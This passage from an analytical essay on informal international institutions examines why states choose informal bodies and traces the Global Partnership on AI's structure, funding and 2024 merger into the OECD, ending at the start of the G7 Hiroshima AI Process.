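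A hypothetical calculation shows what the channel would have to achieve. Suppose that a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. The other government then sends a message saying that it was an accident. After a real accident it would send this message 90 percent of the time. Let q be the probability that it would send the same message after a deliberate attack. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the incident was an accident, given the message, is:

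0.9 / (0.9 + q)

| Chance of the same message after an attack (q) | Probability of an accident, given the message |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent |
| 30 percent | 75 percent |
| 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 50 percent |

In the last row, the message leaves the receiving government exactly as unsure as before. If that government would hold back from retaliating only if it were at least 80 percent sure of an accident, q could be no higher than 22.5 percent. Deniability tends to raise q, because a sender that can later dispute what it said, or what it meant by "accident", risks less by lying.

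A state can send a message that it can deny to outsiders but not to the partner that received it. The United States promised the Soviet Union only in private that it would remove its missiles from Turkey, yet it had done so by April 1963. A secret channel can be reliable if messages follow agreed definitions and both sides keep copies. But secrecy leaves the partner unable to appeal to public opinion if the promise is broken. It also kept the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from showing the world what he had obtained.

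According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements about the US-China channel do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Analysts also differ on what would trigger one. In VOA's report, Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to a website could trigger a notification, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that entered a government database and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. If Washington used one test and Beijing the other, they would draw different conclusions from the absence of an alert.

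The governments may also lack the information they are supposed to share. In *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in a Singapore newspaper, 李 and 赫德林 point out that no US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. Washington could therefore fail to warn Beijing of an incident because the company had not reported it, and Beijing could not distinguish this from concealment.

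## Domestic politics and power as rival explanations

In the efficiency explanation, a state is a single decision-maker that picks the form best suited to a problem. But individual officials negotiate for the state, and they may prefer a form that suits their own interests. When governments disagree about the form, the stronger ones usually get the one they want.

### Ministers and independent agencies

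In *The origins of informality*, Roger (2020) traces the growth of informal bodies to changes in the domestic politics of powerful states. He set out an earlier version of the theory in a 2016 paper and tested it statistically.

In Roger's account, cooperation starts when a problem crosses borders and a domestic public body takes the lead on it. Ministers and their departments usually prefer a treaty. Signing one impresses voters and protects the minister's policy after an election, because the next government will find it hard to leave. Independent agencies, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, usually prefer an informal arrangement. Their heads serve fixed terms and can decide many questions on expert grounds. A treaty would give legislators, lawyers and diplomats a say in the agencies' work.

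Ministers and agencies may not get the form of cooperation they prefer. Ministers who expect their legislature to block a treaty may accept an informal body instead. In the 1940s, US officials built up GATT after domestic interest groups opposed the International Trade Organization and the membership of Congress changed in 1948. Agencies lose control of their cooperation when ministries take an interest in it. US and European competition authorities kept their cooperation informal until the 1980s, when their work began to overlap with trade policy. Trade officials then joined in, and were much more willing than the competition authorities to take the subject to the World Trade Organization, where developing countries later blocked it.

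If governments want different forms, Roger expects the government with the most bargaining power to prevail. European governments may have wanted a more formal trade organization than GATT, but the United States was too important to the postwar economy for them to insist.

Vabulas and Snidal treat informality as the default in their 2011 draft. In Roger's account, elected politicians start out wanting a treaty, so their use of informal bodies needs explaining.

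### A test on 90 organizations

Roger tested the theory on 90 organizations, formal and informal, that 25 members of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) created among themselves between 1950 and 2005. For each one he compiled a list of the people who negotiated it. A delegate from an independent agency scored +1 and any other delegate scored −1. He then averaged the scores within each delegation and weighted the averages by the size of the economy:

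Autonomy = sum over all states of (average delegate score × share of the group's combined GDP)

For example, a state with three-quarters of the combined GDP might send four delegates, three of them from independent agencies, for an average of 0.5. The only other state might send two ministry officials, for an average of −1. The organization would score 0.5 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.125, so agencies would be slightly dominant.

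Roger measured domestic constraints with an existing index of how many actors in a country can veto a policy, again weighted by GDP. He added seven measures from efficiency theories, such as uncertainty and the scope for opportunism, and estimated how each factor changed the probability that an organization was informal. Four had a statistically significant effect.

| Factor, raised by one standard deviation | Approximate change in the probability that the organization is informal |
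|---|---|
| Autonomy of the negotiators | +20 percentage points |
| Domestic constraints | +13 percentage points |
| Scope for opportunism | −15 percentage points |
| Need for confidentiality | −9 percentage points |

The result for opportunism supports the efficiency theory, because states tended to choose formal bodies where cheating was a danger. The result for confidentiality contradicts the theory and counts against the idea that states choose informal bodies to keep secrets. Uncertainty and urgency, two of the most common explanations for informality, had no significant effect.

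The evidence is stronger for the part of the theory that concerns agencies (autonomy) than for the part that concerns ratification (domestic constraints). Roger reran the analysis in seven other ways, and autonomy remained significant at the 5 percent level in all of them. Domestic constraints were significant at that level in only one, and at the weaker 10 percent level in the other six.

A defender of the efficiency theory could reply that governments leave easy technical problems to agencies and send ministers for hard ones. Agencies and informal bodies would then appear together because both suit easy problems. Roger checked this by comparing organizations that were similar in opportunism, confidentiality and domestic constraints. Those with more autonomous negotiators were still 27 to 35 percentage points more likely to be informal. However, these estimates are imprecise, and the method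 can't correct for differences he did not measure.

Some of his measures of the efficiency theory are also crude. He assigned uncertainty by subject, so every trade agreement counted as highly uncertain and no human rights agreement did. He treated a body as needing openness if its description contained words such as "technology" or "technical", unless it dealt with security or monetary issues. A weak result for the efficiency theory may therefore reflect a poor measure. The autonomy result has an advantage in the comparison because it rests on lists of delegates, which are more direct evidence.

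The sample covers only bodies whose founders were all among the 25 countries, so it leaves out every body that China helped to found. Roger doubts that the theory applies to autocracies, where rulers face fewer constraints and agencies often lack the independence they have on paper. A review in the journal *Governance*, also titled *The origins of informality* (2020), raises the possibility that non-OECD governments will create or strengthen independent agencies to take part in informal bodies that agencies in powerful OECD states started.

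### Are informal bodies badly matched to their problems?

Roger concludes that many informal bodies may be poorly suited to the problems they are supposed to solve. IBEI, the Barcelona research institute where he worked, states the book's conclusion more bluntly, saying that informality has let the number of institutions grow while their quality has declined, which may leave governments less prepared for the next global crisis.

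Roger's statistical test does not show this directly, because it examines why states chose a form, not how well the body worked. If officials choose a form to protect their autonomy or avoid a vote, it may still suit the problem, but only by luck. Roger adds that bodies dealing with the same problem in different regions, such as money laundering or banking supervision, often differ in formality. The efficiency theory has difficulty explaining this, though governments in one region may trust each other more than those in another. Showing a mismatch between form and problem would require comparing how well formal and informal bodies perform on similar problems.

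### Avoiding the Senate

Under Article II of the Constitution, the US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, but can make a non-binding arrangement without a vote. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore" (quoted in Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2023).

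U.S. presidents now send the Senate very few treaties. They also sign fewer executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require.

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements signed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

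Donald Trump sent only five treaties to the Senate in the first three and a half years of his first term, and Joe Biden sent three through 2022.

Nobody kept a central record of non-binding agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases, one for joint statements and communiqués and one for more formal non-binding agreements. They filed freedom of information requests with more than 20 federal agencies and sued three departments. The databases contain over 3,000 agreements from about three decades. Bradley and colleagues conclude that most of the consequential agreements made by the last three administrations before their study were non-binding.

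Non-binding agreements have other attractions for a president. The executive branch claims it can make them on practically any topic, but most commentators think a president acting alone can make binding agreements only on limited matters. Until September 2023, the executive branch had no duty to report non-binding agreements to Congress or publish them, and the law that took effect that month covers only some of them.

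The two-thirds rule is as old as the Constitution, so it can't by itself explain a recent change. Presidents have long found ways around it. In 1905 Theodore Roosevelt made an agreement to administer customs houses in the Dominican Republic, and defended it by saying it did not bind later administrations. Gridlock in Congress is a better explanation, and Roger suggests it as one cause of the growth in informal bodies. But a president who can't get two-thirds of the Senate may still be able to make a binding executive agreement, with congressional approval or, on some subjects, alone. These agreements have become rarer too, which suggests that presidents want to avoid congressional approval and disclosure in general.

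Bradley and colleagues also surveyed officials and experts in more than a dozen countries and found that many had seen a similar shift away from binding agreements. In countries without a two-thirds rule, something else must explain the shift. Their figures count agreements, most of which create no organization. They show that US officials have strong reasons to avoid a treaty, but this only partly explains why those officials join informal bodies.

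In the efficiency theory, ratification is a transaction cost that a government will accept only when a binding commitment is worth the trouble. Hathaway's presentation to the Council of Europe, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists reasons a binding commitment might be worth it. Breaking a binding agreement can affect a state's reputation and bring penalties from its partners, domestic courts may enforce the agreement, and signing it sends a signal. If presidents avoid treaties mainly where these benefits are small, ratification explains little that the efficiency theory doesn't.

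The Iran agreement is hard to reconcile with that reply. The danger of cheating was unusually high, so the efficiency theory would predict a treaty, but Kerry gave the Senate as the reason there wasn't one. The administration could conclude the agreement without a vote, but Iran received a weaker promise, from which the next administration withdrew in 2018. The efficiency theory explains such cases poorly because the officials who avoid ratification don't bear all the consequences of a weak commitment.

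### What strong states gain

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, objects to the efficiency theory on different grounds. Two arrangements can be equally efficient and still favour different states, so efficiency alone can't determine which one states will choose.

Stone studies informal influence inside formal organizations and distinguishes three sources of power. A state has structural power if it has attractive alternatives to cooperating and would hurt the other states by using them. Formal power comes from votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying an organization's executive.

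Stone describes an implicit bargain between strong and weak states. A strong state can't credibly promise to follow rules that badly damage its interests, because it would do well enough outside the organization. Weaker states therefore let it take control temporarily when its interests are most at stake. In return, they get more formal control in ordinary times than their strength would justify. Informal influence is fairly easy in the International Monetary Fund, because the executive board is weak and decision-making is opaque, but harder in the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, because judgments need legal reasons.

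Stone expects more informality where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change quickly. As power spreads, he expects states to need more transparent and legalized rules to sustain a high level of cooperation.

His bargain does not easily apply to a body with no treaty. Weak states there have no legally guaranteed votes to compensate them for the leading state's influence. They may join anyway because they can leave with few consequences, or because staying out would be worse. The strong states may also not need the weak states and leave them out.

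Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, argue that wholly informal bodies are useful to both established and rising powers while the balance between them is changing. Neither side wants to fix its position in a treaty that may soon look outdated. Established powers use informal bodies to preserve the existing order, as they have in the G7, which kept China out. Rising powers use them to demand a larger role, as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have in the BRICS group. The two sides also meet in bodies such as the G20, which became a leaders' summit in 2008 because Western governments needed China and India's help managing the financial crisis.

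Vabulas and Snidal studied informal bodies created after 1990 that included the United States, China or both. About 35 percent had the United States but not China, 29 percent had China but not the United States, and 35 percent had both. Those with both became more common after 2008. Vabulas and Snidal call these figures only suggestive. Membership is a rough guide to purpose. The China–Japan–South Korea summit, for example, counts under their rule as a body that China uses to challenge the existing order, although Japan and South Korea are US allies.

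Power politics can cause the deadlock in formal bodies that Abbott and Faude describe. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, give the example of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group. After Russia's veto prevented the UN Security Council from acting on the invasion of Ukraine, other states created the group in April 2022 to coordinate military support. It has 57 member states plus the European Union.

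The efficiency theory can explain much of this too. A deadlocked council is useless for the task, and the G7 countries could not have waited years to negotiate a treaty. When the BRICS governments wanted to lend money, they set up a bank with a permanent headquarters in Shanghai, so the task still influenced the form of institution they chose.

A more basic weakness of the power explanation is that it predicts whose preference will win but not what that preference will be. In the conventional view described by Vabulas and Snidal, powerful states create formal organizations to lock in their advantages before others catch up. Biedermann and Stephen expect strong states to avoid binding rules, which they see as concessions to weaker ones. These views can't both be true of the same state at the same time, so anyone using the theory needs independent evidence of what the leading state wants. Roger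 also tested whether organizations were more likely to be informal if the United States, Britain or France helped negotiate them, and found no significant effect.

### Cheap communication

Manulak and Snidal focus on what has made informal bodies practical rather than on why states want them. In November 1866 the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Because communication was so expensive, it made sense to gather diplomats and technical experts in a few places, and formal organizations with headquarters and permanent missions developed to meet this need. Leaders rarely met because travel was slow. Woodrow Wilson needed nine days to cross the Atlantic in 1919, but by the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower could do it in nine hours. Only 13 of the 149 informal bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset date from before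 1970.

Leaders can now meet often, and officials in different capitals can work together by email and video, so a group can do without much of what a secretariat used to provide. Manulak and Snidal illustrate this with the Proliferation Security Initiative, which eleven countries established two weeks after George W. Bush proposed it in May 2003. Military, customs and intelligence officials do most of the work through a network of experts from 21 countries, and Germany runs a password-protected website for them. The example is more persuasive because Manulak and Snidal consider such cooperation unlikely in this field, where sharing intelligence is so sensitive.

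Cheap communication also shifts influence toward countries with large bureaucracies, because national officials can do the work themselves instead of relying on a secretariat. Small countries used to benefit from a secretariat's expertise and could concentrate their few diplomats at its headquarters.

This account is close to the efficiency theory, since falling communication costs are falling transaction costs, but it predicts that states will create informal bodies when running them becomes cheaper, even if the problems have not changed. One objection is that email is just as cheap for formal organizations. Manulak and Snidal reply that secretariats, permanent missions and foreign ministries have an interest in keeping the work at headquarters. Cheap communication is also available in every field, so it can't explain why states use informal bodies in some and treaties in others. Working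 networks of officials might explain the difference, because they are better developed in some fields than in others.

Informal cooperation isn't always cheap. Manulak and Snidal note that the G8 and G20 summits Canada hosted in 2010 cost more than twice the OECD's annual budget. Power and the preferences of negotiators also explain the form of the Proliferation Security Initiative about as well as their theory does. The United States led its design, and the officials involved disliked international bureaucracy.

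### Predictions for AI

All four explanations can account for an informal AI body after states have created it. They differ more in their predictions about where such bodies appear and how they change.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | States formalize cooperation as uncertainty about the technology falls | States agree on the facts and the risks of cheating, but the body stays informal |
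| Domestic politics | Bodies stay informal wherever ratification is hard | States that could easily ratify a treaty also stay informal, or a state with difficult ratification pushes for a treaty |
| Power | The form follows the preference of the state with the most AI capability | Other states impose a form that the leading state opposed |
| Supply | New bodies appear where officials already work together | Leaders create lasting bodies in fields where officials had no earlier contact |

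Several of these predictions are hard to separate in the case of the United States. It is one of the two leading AI powers, its treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and its agencies already have extensive contacts abroad. An informal body led by Washington is therefore equally consistent with the explanations based on power, domestic politics and supply. While the technology remains uncertain, such a body is also consistent with the efficiency explanation.

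Cases without the United States are more useful, because if countries with easy ratification still chose an informal body, the Senate could not be the reason. If a new US administration wanted a different form and the other states followed, although the technology and its risks were much the same, that would support the power explanation over the efficiency one. Attendance lists from founding meetings would show whether independent agencies or ministries were in charge, which is the part of Roger's theory with the best evidence.

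The efficiency prediction will take longest to test. Vabulas and Snidal find that states generally keep bodies informal for long periods, although they could readily formalize them. That seems to count against the prediction, unless the uncertainty lasted as long. Uncertainty about AI may not fall for years, and a body that stays informal in the meantime is weak evidence for or against the efficiency theory.

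## Working without staff or a budget: the Global Partnership on AI

Without a secretariat of their own, informal bodies rely on rotating chairs, working groups, borrowed staff and other organizations to set the agenda, write the papers and pay for the meetings. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union launched in 2020, depended on most of these until it merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024.

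### Deciding together without delegating

States pool decisions when they make them jointly. According to *Soft Pooling* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Kenneth Abbott and Thomas Biersteker, informal bodies let states do this without delegating, which would mean giving someone authority to act for them. Soft pooling also creates no legal duties. States usually decide by consensus, record the result in a declaration or memorandum of understanding, and let a rotating chair handle the administration. The chapter describes these decisions as politically binding, presumably because a minister who ignores one has to face the same colleagues at the next meeting.

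Hooghe and Marks measured pooling and delegation separately in 72 international organizations and found almost no correlation between them (r = 0.02). Members of the International Maritime Organization decide many matters by majority vote but delegate little to its 300 staff, who mainly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, members keep their national vetoes, but the secretariat drafts legislation and can take members to court.

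By Hooghe and Marks's measure, an organization pools more authority when its members can be outvoted and its decisions are binding. A group that works by consensus and creates no legal duties therefore pools almost none. Soft pooling is a claim about how governments behave after they agree, so the group's written rules are poor evidence for it.

### Chairs, hosts and other organizations

A rotating chair costs the group nothing, but the officials running it change every year. Some groups reduce the disruption by having the previous, current and next chairs work together. At GPAI's ministerial meeting in July 2024, for example, India presided, and ministers from Japan, the outgoing chair, and Serbia, the incoming one, also spoke (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council*, 2024).

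A borrowed secretariat gives more continuity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has its secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and staffs it mostly with officials on loan from the Committee's members. The Committee gets experienced staff and an office without founding its own organization. But a host has its own members and financial rules, and may decline to continue the arrangement on the same terms.

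Informal groups can also get work done through orchestration, which means steering other organizations or firms by request, endorsement and support, without authority over them. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling 2021) examines how the G7 and G20 do this with formal organizations, in cases including money laundering and financial stability. The main difficulty is a trade-off between competence and control, because governments want the formal organization's expertise but can undermine it by directing its work too closely. Hagebölling finds that the G7 and G20 manage this trade-off by placing universal organizations in a wider set of institutions with different roles.

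Orchestration also creates work for the orchestrator. Hagebölling traces how the G20 added organizational structure as its members moved from managing a financial crisis to steering policy on many subjects. He calls the result "centralization without independence" because the presidency coordinates a great deal but is still one member's government, not a separate body.

### Why members delegate more over time

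*Informal organizations over time* (2024), an article in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, examines why members of informal organizations increase delegation. This is puzzling because one of the main advantages of these organizations, according to the article, is that their design limits how much authority states can delegate, so members who delegate more give up part of that advantage.

*Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) traces the growth of delegation in international organizations to their founding contracts. An open-ended contract lets members discover new ways to cooperate as they go, which leads them to delegate more, while delegation under other contracts tends to stay the same or decline. The paper reports robust support for this after controlling for other explanations. An informal body has no contract in the legal sense, but its terms of reference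 might have a similar effect.

Abbott and Biersteker argue in *Informality in Global Governance* that informal bodies do not have to become formal eventually. They acknowledge that many formal institutions began as informal ones, and that some networks of regulators now have nearly as much formal structure as treaty organizations.

### From a panel to a partnership

The idea for GPAI came from Canada and France. Before the G7 summit of June 2018, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and that December they published its mandate. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a chamber of commerce's copy of the launch announcement, describes the later steps. By the Biarritz summit in August 2019, the panel had become a "global partnership". In October, Macron announced that a secretariat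 at the OECD and two centres of expertise would support it.

GPAI's original name recalled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. GPAI never became an equivalent for AI, although one sentence of its 2022 terms of reference still follows the climate panel's mandate closely, including the phrase "adaptation and mitigation".

The United States was slow to back the plan. Science|Business (2024) reports that Washington was reluctant to do anything that might weaken the lead of US companies, which make most of the AI technology on the market. In May 2020, the United States agreed with the other G7 countries to launch the partnership and became a founding member the next month.

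The version of GPAI that the United States joined required little of its members. According to GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership would concentrate on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it would not work on national defence. These limits fit the view that the most powerful state gets the form it wants, but they don't show that Washington demanded them. Canada and France may have wanted practical projects anyway, since the OECD had already adopted AI principles in 2019.

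The founders launched GPAI on 15 June 2020, before the OECD had settled the terms for hosting the secretariat. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The founders also asked GPAI's experts to look into how AI could help with the COVID-19 pandemic.

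Membership grew quickly. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined the 15 founders after the first Council meeting, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. After the November 2022 summit there were 29 members (28 countries and the European Union), according to Wikipedia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, but China never joined.

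### Who did the work and who paid

Under the 2022 terms, ministers met once a year as the GPAI Council, which had the final say. Lower-ranking officials from every member met three times a year. Members could decide most matters by a two-thirds vote, but voted only if somebody objected.

The partnership allowed two-thirds voting, although *Soft Pooling* describes informal bodies as working by consensus. Members could probably accept being outvoted because membership created no legal rights or obligations, and any member could leave by sending a letter to the secretariat.

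The experts had an unusually strong position. They took part as individuals rather than as representatives of a country, and could nominate themselves. Experts and government representatives each held six of the 12 seats on the Steering Committee, which prepared the annual work plan for the Council's approval. A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes if all the seats were full, so neither side could win without at least two votes from the other. The working groups carried out the approved projects, and the experts who signed off on the groups' reports were solely responsible for them.

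This structure had three sources of support. The government in the chair organized the annual summit. The secretariat at the OECD in Paris prepared Council meetings, wrote minutes and administered some of the elections, but the terms kept it out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. National centres supported the experts. A centre in Montreal assisted the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one in Paris, at the French research institute Inria, assisted the other two. Japan had added a third centre in Tokyo by June 2024.

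Members funded the secretariat through equal, formally voluntary contributions. By 2024 each member's share was EUR 54,000. If that was an annual figure and all 29 members paid, the secretariat had about EUR 1.6 million a year. Canada, France and Japan paid for their own centres. The terms also mentioned a common fund for projects, but in 2022 the members had not yet written the rules for running it.

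### A hybrid case

The four questions for classifying a body give a mixed answer for GPAI before the merger.

1. Is there a treaty? No. The terms of reference rule out legal obligations. A memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD covered the hosting of the secretariat.

2. Whose staff serve it? The OECD hosted the secretariat, and three members ran the centres. These people assisted the members and experts but did not direct them.

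3. Who pays? All the members paid for the secretariat, but the working groups depended on a few governments. If Canada had closed the Montreal centre, two of the four groups would have lost their support.

4. Who are the members? They were countries and the European Union, and ministers sat on the Council. Firms, trade unions and civil society took part through the experts. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states remain the decisive actors even in AI bodies that involve many other groups, and GPAI's rules fit that description because the Council could reject any project.

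GPAI's secretariat makes it hard to classify. Under Vabulas and Snidal's rules, a named secretariat at a permanent address disqualifies a body, and "the GPAI Secretariat" at the OECD in Paris comes close to that. But GPAI's host had no authority over its decisions, which was also true of the Global Forum on Migration and Development, a body they count as informal. GPAI was therefore a hybrid, informal in law but with staff and money that others supplied. Under Roger and Rowan's purely legal definition, it was simply informal.

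### The hosting agreement runs out

The memorandum on hosting was due to end in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new one that year but failed. A concept note by GPAI (2024) records the failure but gives no reason. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and the chair proposed a small working group to find a lasting arrangement.

The working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its existing governance and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. On 7 March, officials from the member governments chose the joint body and asked for a design that would keep the name, include more countries, serve the members and involve experts. Macron and Trudeau discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy that June, according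 to Science|Business.

The final approval was hurried. Members normally had two weeks to object to a written proposal under the 2022 terms, but officials approved the final text on 26 June and ministers had only until 28 June to comment, after which silence counted as consent. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June, and ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

The stated purpose was mostly administrative. The OECD had been running separate secretariats for GPAI and its own AI work, and both organizations had networks of experts. According to the concept note, the change would lower costs and reduce duplication. An OECD official told Science|Business that the savings would also make it cheaper for developing countries to join.

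The merger reversed an earlier position. In their declaration of December 2023, GPAI's ministers had committed to strengthening its "unique and independent identity". The New Delhi declaration repeats that phrase three paragraphs before announcing the merger (GPAI, 2024).

### What the merger changed

The table compares the 2022 terms of reference with the 2024 concept note.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
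|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 44 countries at first, with the EU also taking part |
| Admission of new members | Two-thirds vote | Consensus |
| Other decisions | Usually two-thirds, if anyone objected | Consensus |
| Secretariat | Separate team at the OECD | Part of the OECD's AI programme |
| Funding | Equal voluntary shares, EUR 54,000 each | OECD core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from members that don't pay into it |
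| Experts' formal role | Half the votes on the Steering Committee | Seats on a Steering Group that takes no decisions |
| Reports | Experts responsible for their own | Members' approval needed to use the GPAI name |

The merger added only countries that already belonged to the OECD, so it brought no developing country from outside the OECD into GPAI. The OECD had 38 members, and GPAI had six members outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Based on Wikipedia's count of GPAI's earlier membership, 16 OECD countries joined through the merger.

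The six countries outside the OECD gained a formal guarantee of equality, and their fee fell by almost two-thirds. Every member has the same say in the partnership's decisions, and the OECD was arranging for nationals of the six to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. The six can block a budget proposal inside the partnership, but the partnership's budget ultimately forms part of the OECD's overall budget. Only OECD members vote on that larger budget, which pays for nearly all of the partnership.

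The change from two-thirds voting to consensus also means that the merged body pools less authority, in Hooghe and Marks's sense, than the informal one did. Their theory only partly explains this. They expect states to be less willing to give up national vetoes in organizations with a broader policy scope, and the merged body covers more policy work. But they also find more majority voting in larger organizations, and GPAI dropped it just as it grew. The simplest explanation is that GPAI adopted the OECD's way of working. Members may also object more to being outvoted when a report carries the OECD's logo.

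At the same time, members delegated more to the secretariat. The old secretariat had to stay out of the substance of projects. The new one drafts an outline of each report with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group, then to the Plenary (the main working body of all the members). It then writes the full text and brings it back for approval. Members still decide what to publish, but OECD staff now write much of the text.

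The experts lost the most formal power. Their working-group chairs attend the Plenary as observers and can speak but not decide. The national centres also have seats on the Steering Group. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme, but only under a separate brand and without money from the partnership's budget. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. The expert community is larger, however, with over 500 experts in the merged network. The 2022 terms limited GPAI to six per member, or 174 for 29 members.

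The new GPAI still has no treaty of its own, but it works inside the OECD, which does. Vabulas and Snidal's 2020 rules exclude groups inside treaty-based organizations from the informal category. New members also formalize their entry by exchanging letters with the OECD.

### Since the merger

Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, have joined since 2024. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* listed 46 countries and the European Union as members in July 2026. In New Delhi, ministers had promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries, and the OECD official who spoke to Science|Business had said that Africa was a priority. Two years later, Senegal, which joined before the merger, was still the only African member. The annual fee is EUR 20,000, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Applicants must also endorse the OECD's AI principles, show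 a record of promoting responsible AI and supply qualified experts, and any existing member can block them.

Ministers have agreed on fewer joint texts. The merged Council adopted a declaration in Belgrade in December 2024, the latest listed in OECD's *GPAI Declarations*. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) published a summary statement by the co-chairs, Singapore and South Korea, which commits the other members to less than a declaration would. Ministers also met alongside a larger event, the AI Impact Summit, whereas GPAI used to hold its own summit. These changes may reflect a crowded diplomatic calendar more than a loss of interest, and the 2024 concept note allowed for either a statement or a declaration.

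The merged body's other output is hard to measure because reports that members approve carry both logos, and the OECD might have produced some of them anyway. The OECD also does AI work for the G7, but under a separate mandate, so that work is not an achievement of GPAI.

### Did informality fail, or was it a cheap trial?

GPAI may have failed because it lacked resources. Its members had to renew their contributions every year, and the 2022 terms made even the secretariat's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The experts depended on centres that a few governments paid for. When the hosting agreement ran out, members could have kept GPAI independent by finding another secretariat, but they chose not to.

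But a government that can afford a national AI strategy can afford EUR 54,000, and the concept note describes problems of duplication and complexity, not unpaid contributions. Many members were also paying twice, because they belonged to the OECD and already funded its AI work. The merger let them stop paying separately for GPAI while keeping the service. If GPAI was short of resources, it was probably because members did not value its independence enough to pay for it separately.

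The other reading is that GPAI was a cheap trial. Vabulas and Snidal describe informal bodies as low-risk forums for developing solutions that formal organizations can later carry out. Several parts of GPAI survived in the OECD, including the name, the national centres and a place for non-OECD countries such as India and Brazil. The OECD now lets non-members decide on AI policy work as equals, which might have been harder to arrange if they had not spent four years working with OECD countries in GPAI.

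GPAI is hard to read as a trial. Abbott and Biersteker say that states may use informal cooperation to explore a field with few institutions, but the OECD already had its AI principles when GPAI began. A trial should also end with some assessment of its results, and the concept note contains none for the working groups' projects. The merger weakened or dropped the features that most distinguished GPAI from the OECD, such as the experts' votes and their control over their own reports. The founders also did not present GPAI as temporary.

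The timing fits poorly with the efficiency theory, which predicts that states formalize cooperation as uncertainty falls. Uncertainty about AI did not obviously fall between 2020 and 2024, when chatbots came into general use and governments began to worry about much more capable systems. A deadline in a hosting agreement explains the date of the merger better. The savings in transaction costs from combining two secretariats do fit the theory. The growth in delegation fits too, since Hooghe and Marks would expect it in a larger body with a broader programme. Lenz and colleagues' account fits less well. GPAI's purpose was fairly open-ended, but its members delegated more when an agreement expired, not because they had discovered a new task.

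On balance, the evidence favours a narrower version of the first reading. GPAI had operated for four years without a treaty, and nothing in the concept note suggests that members felt they needed one. Its weak point was the borrowed secretariat, because the host was also doing similar work for most of the same governments. The trial reading describes part of the result, but little suggests that anyone intended it.

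Records of the failed 2023 talks could change this assessment. If members refused to pay for a separate secretariat, that would support the resource explanation. If they could have paid but disagreed with the OECD over who would control the staff, the problem was the choice of host, and another host might have kept GPAI independent for longer.

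## Agreeing quickly and reporting voluntarily: the G7 Hiroshima Process

The OECD staff who took over GPAI's work also run a reporting scheme for companies that develop advanced AI, which they do for the G7 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Leaders of the G7 countries and the European Union started that process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Its main product is a code of conduct, which is soft law addressed to companies rather than governments.

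The process has no legal basis or members beyond those of the G7, so it is a line of work within an informal body, not a separate organization. The government that holds the G7's annual presidency chairs the talks. The OECD supplies staff at the G7's request, which is an example of orchestration. In the G7 (2026) declaration on digital policy and technology, ministers described this support as coming from the OECD "through the Global Partnership on AI", so the Hiroshima Process and the partnership now depend on the same secretariat.

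### Five months for the text, 23 for the first reports

The G7 governments wrote the code quickly but took much longer to set up a way of finding out what companies did with it.

| Date | Step | Months since the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Leaders start the process | 0 |
| 30 October 2023 | Leaders publish guiding principles and an 11-action code of conduct | 5 |
| December 2023 | Leaders endorse the full framework | About 7 |
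| February 2025 | The OECD opens the reporting framework | 21 |
| April 2025 | The OECD publishes the first reports | 23 |
| May 2026 | The OECD launches a revised version | 36 |

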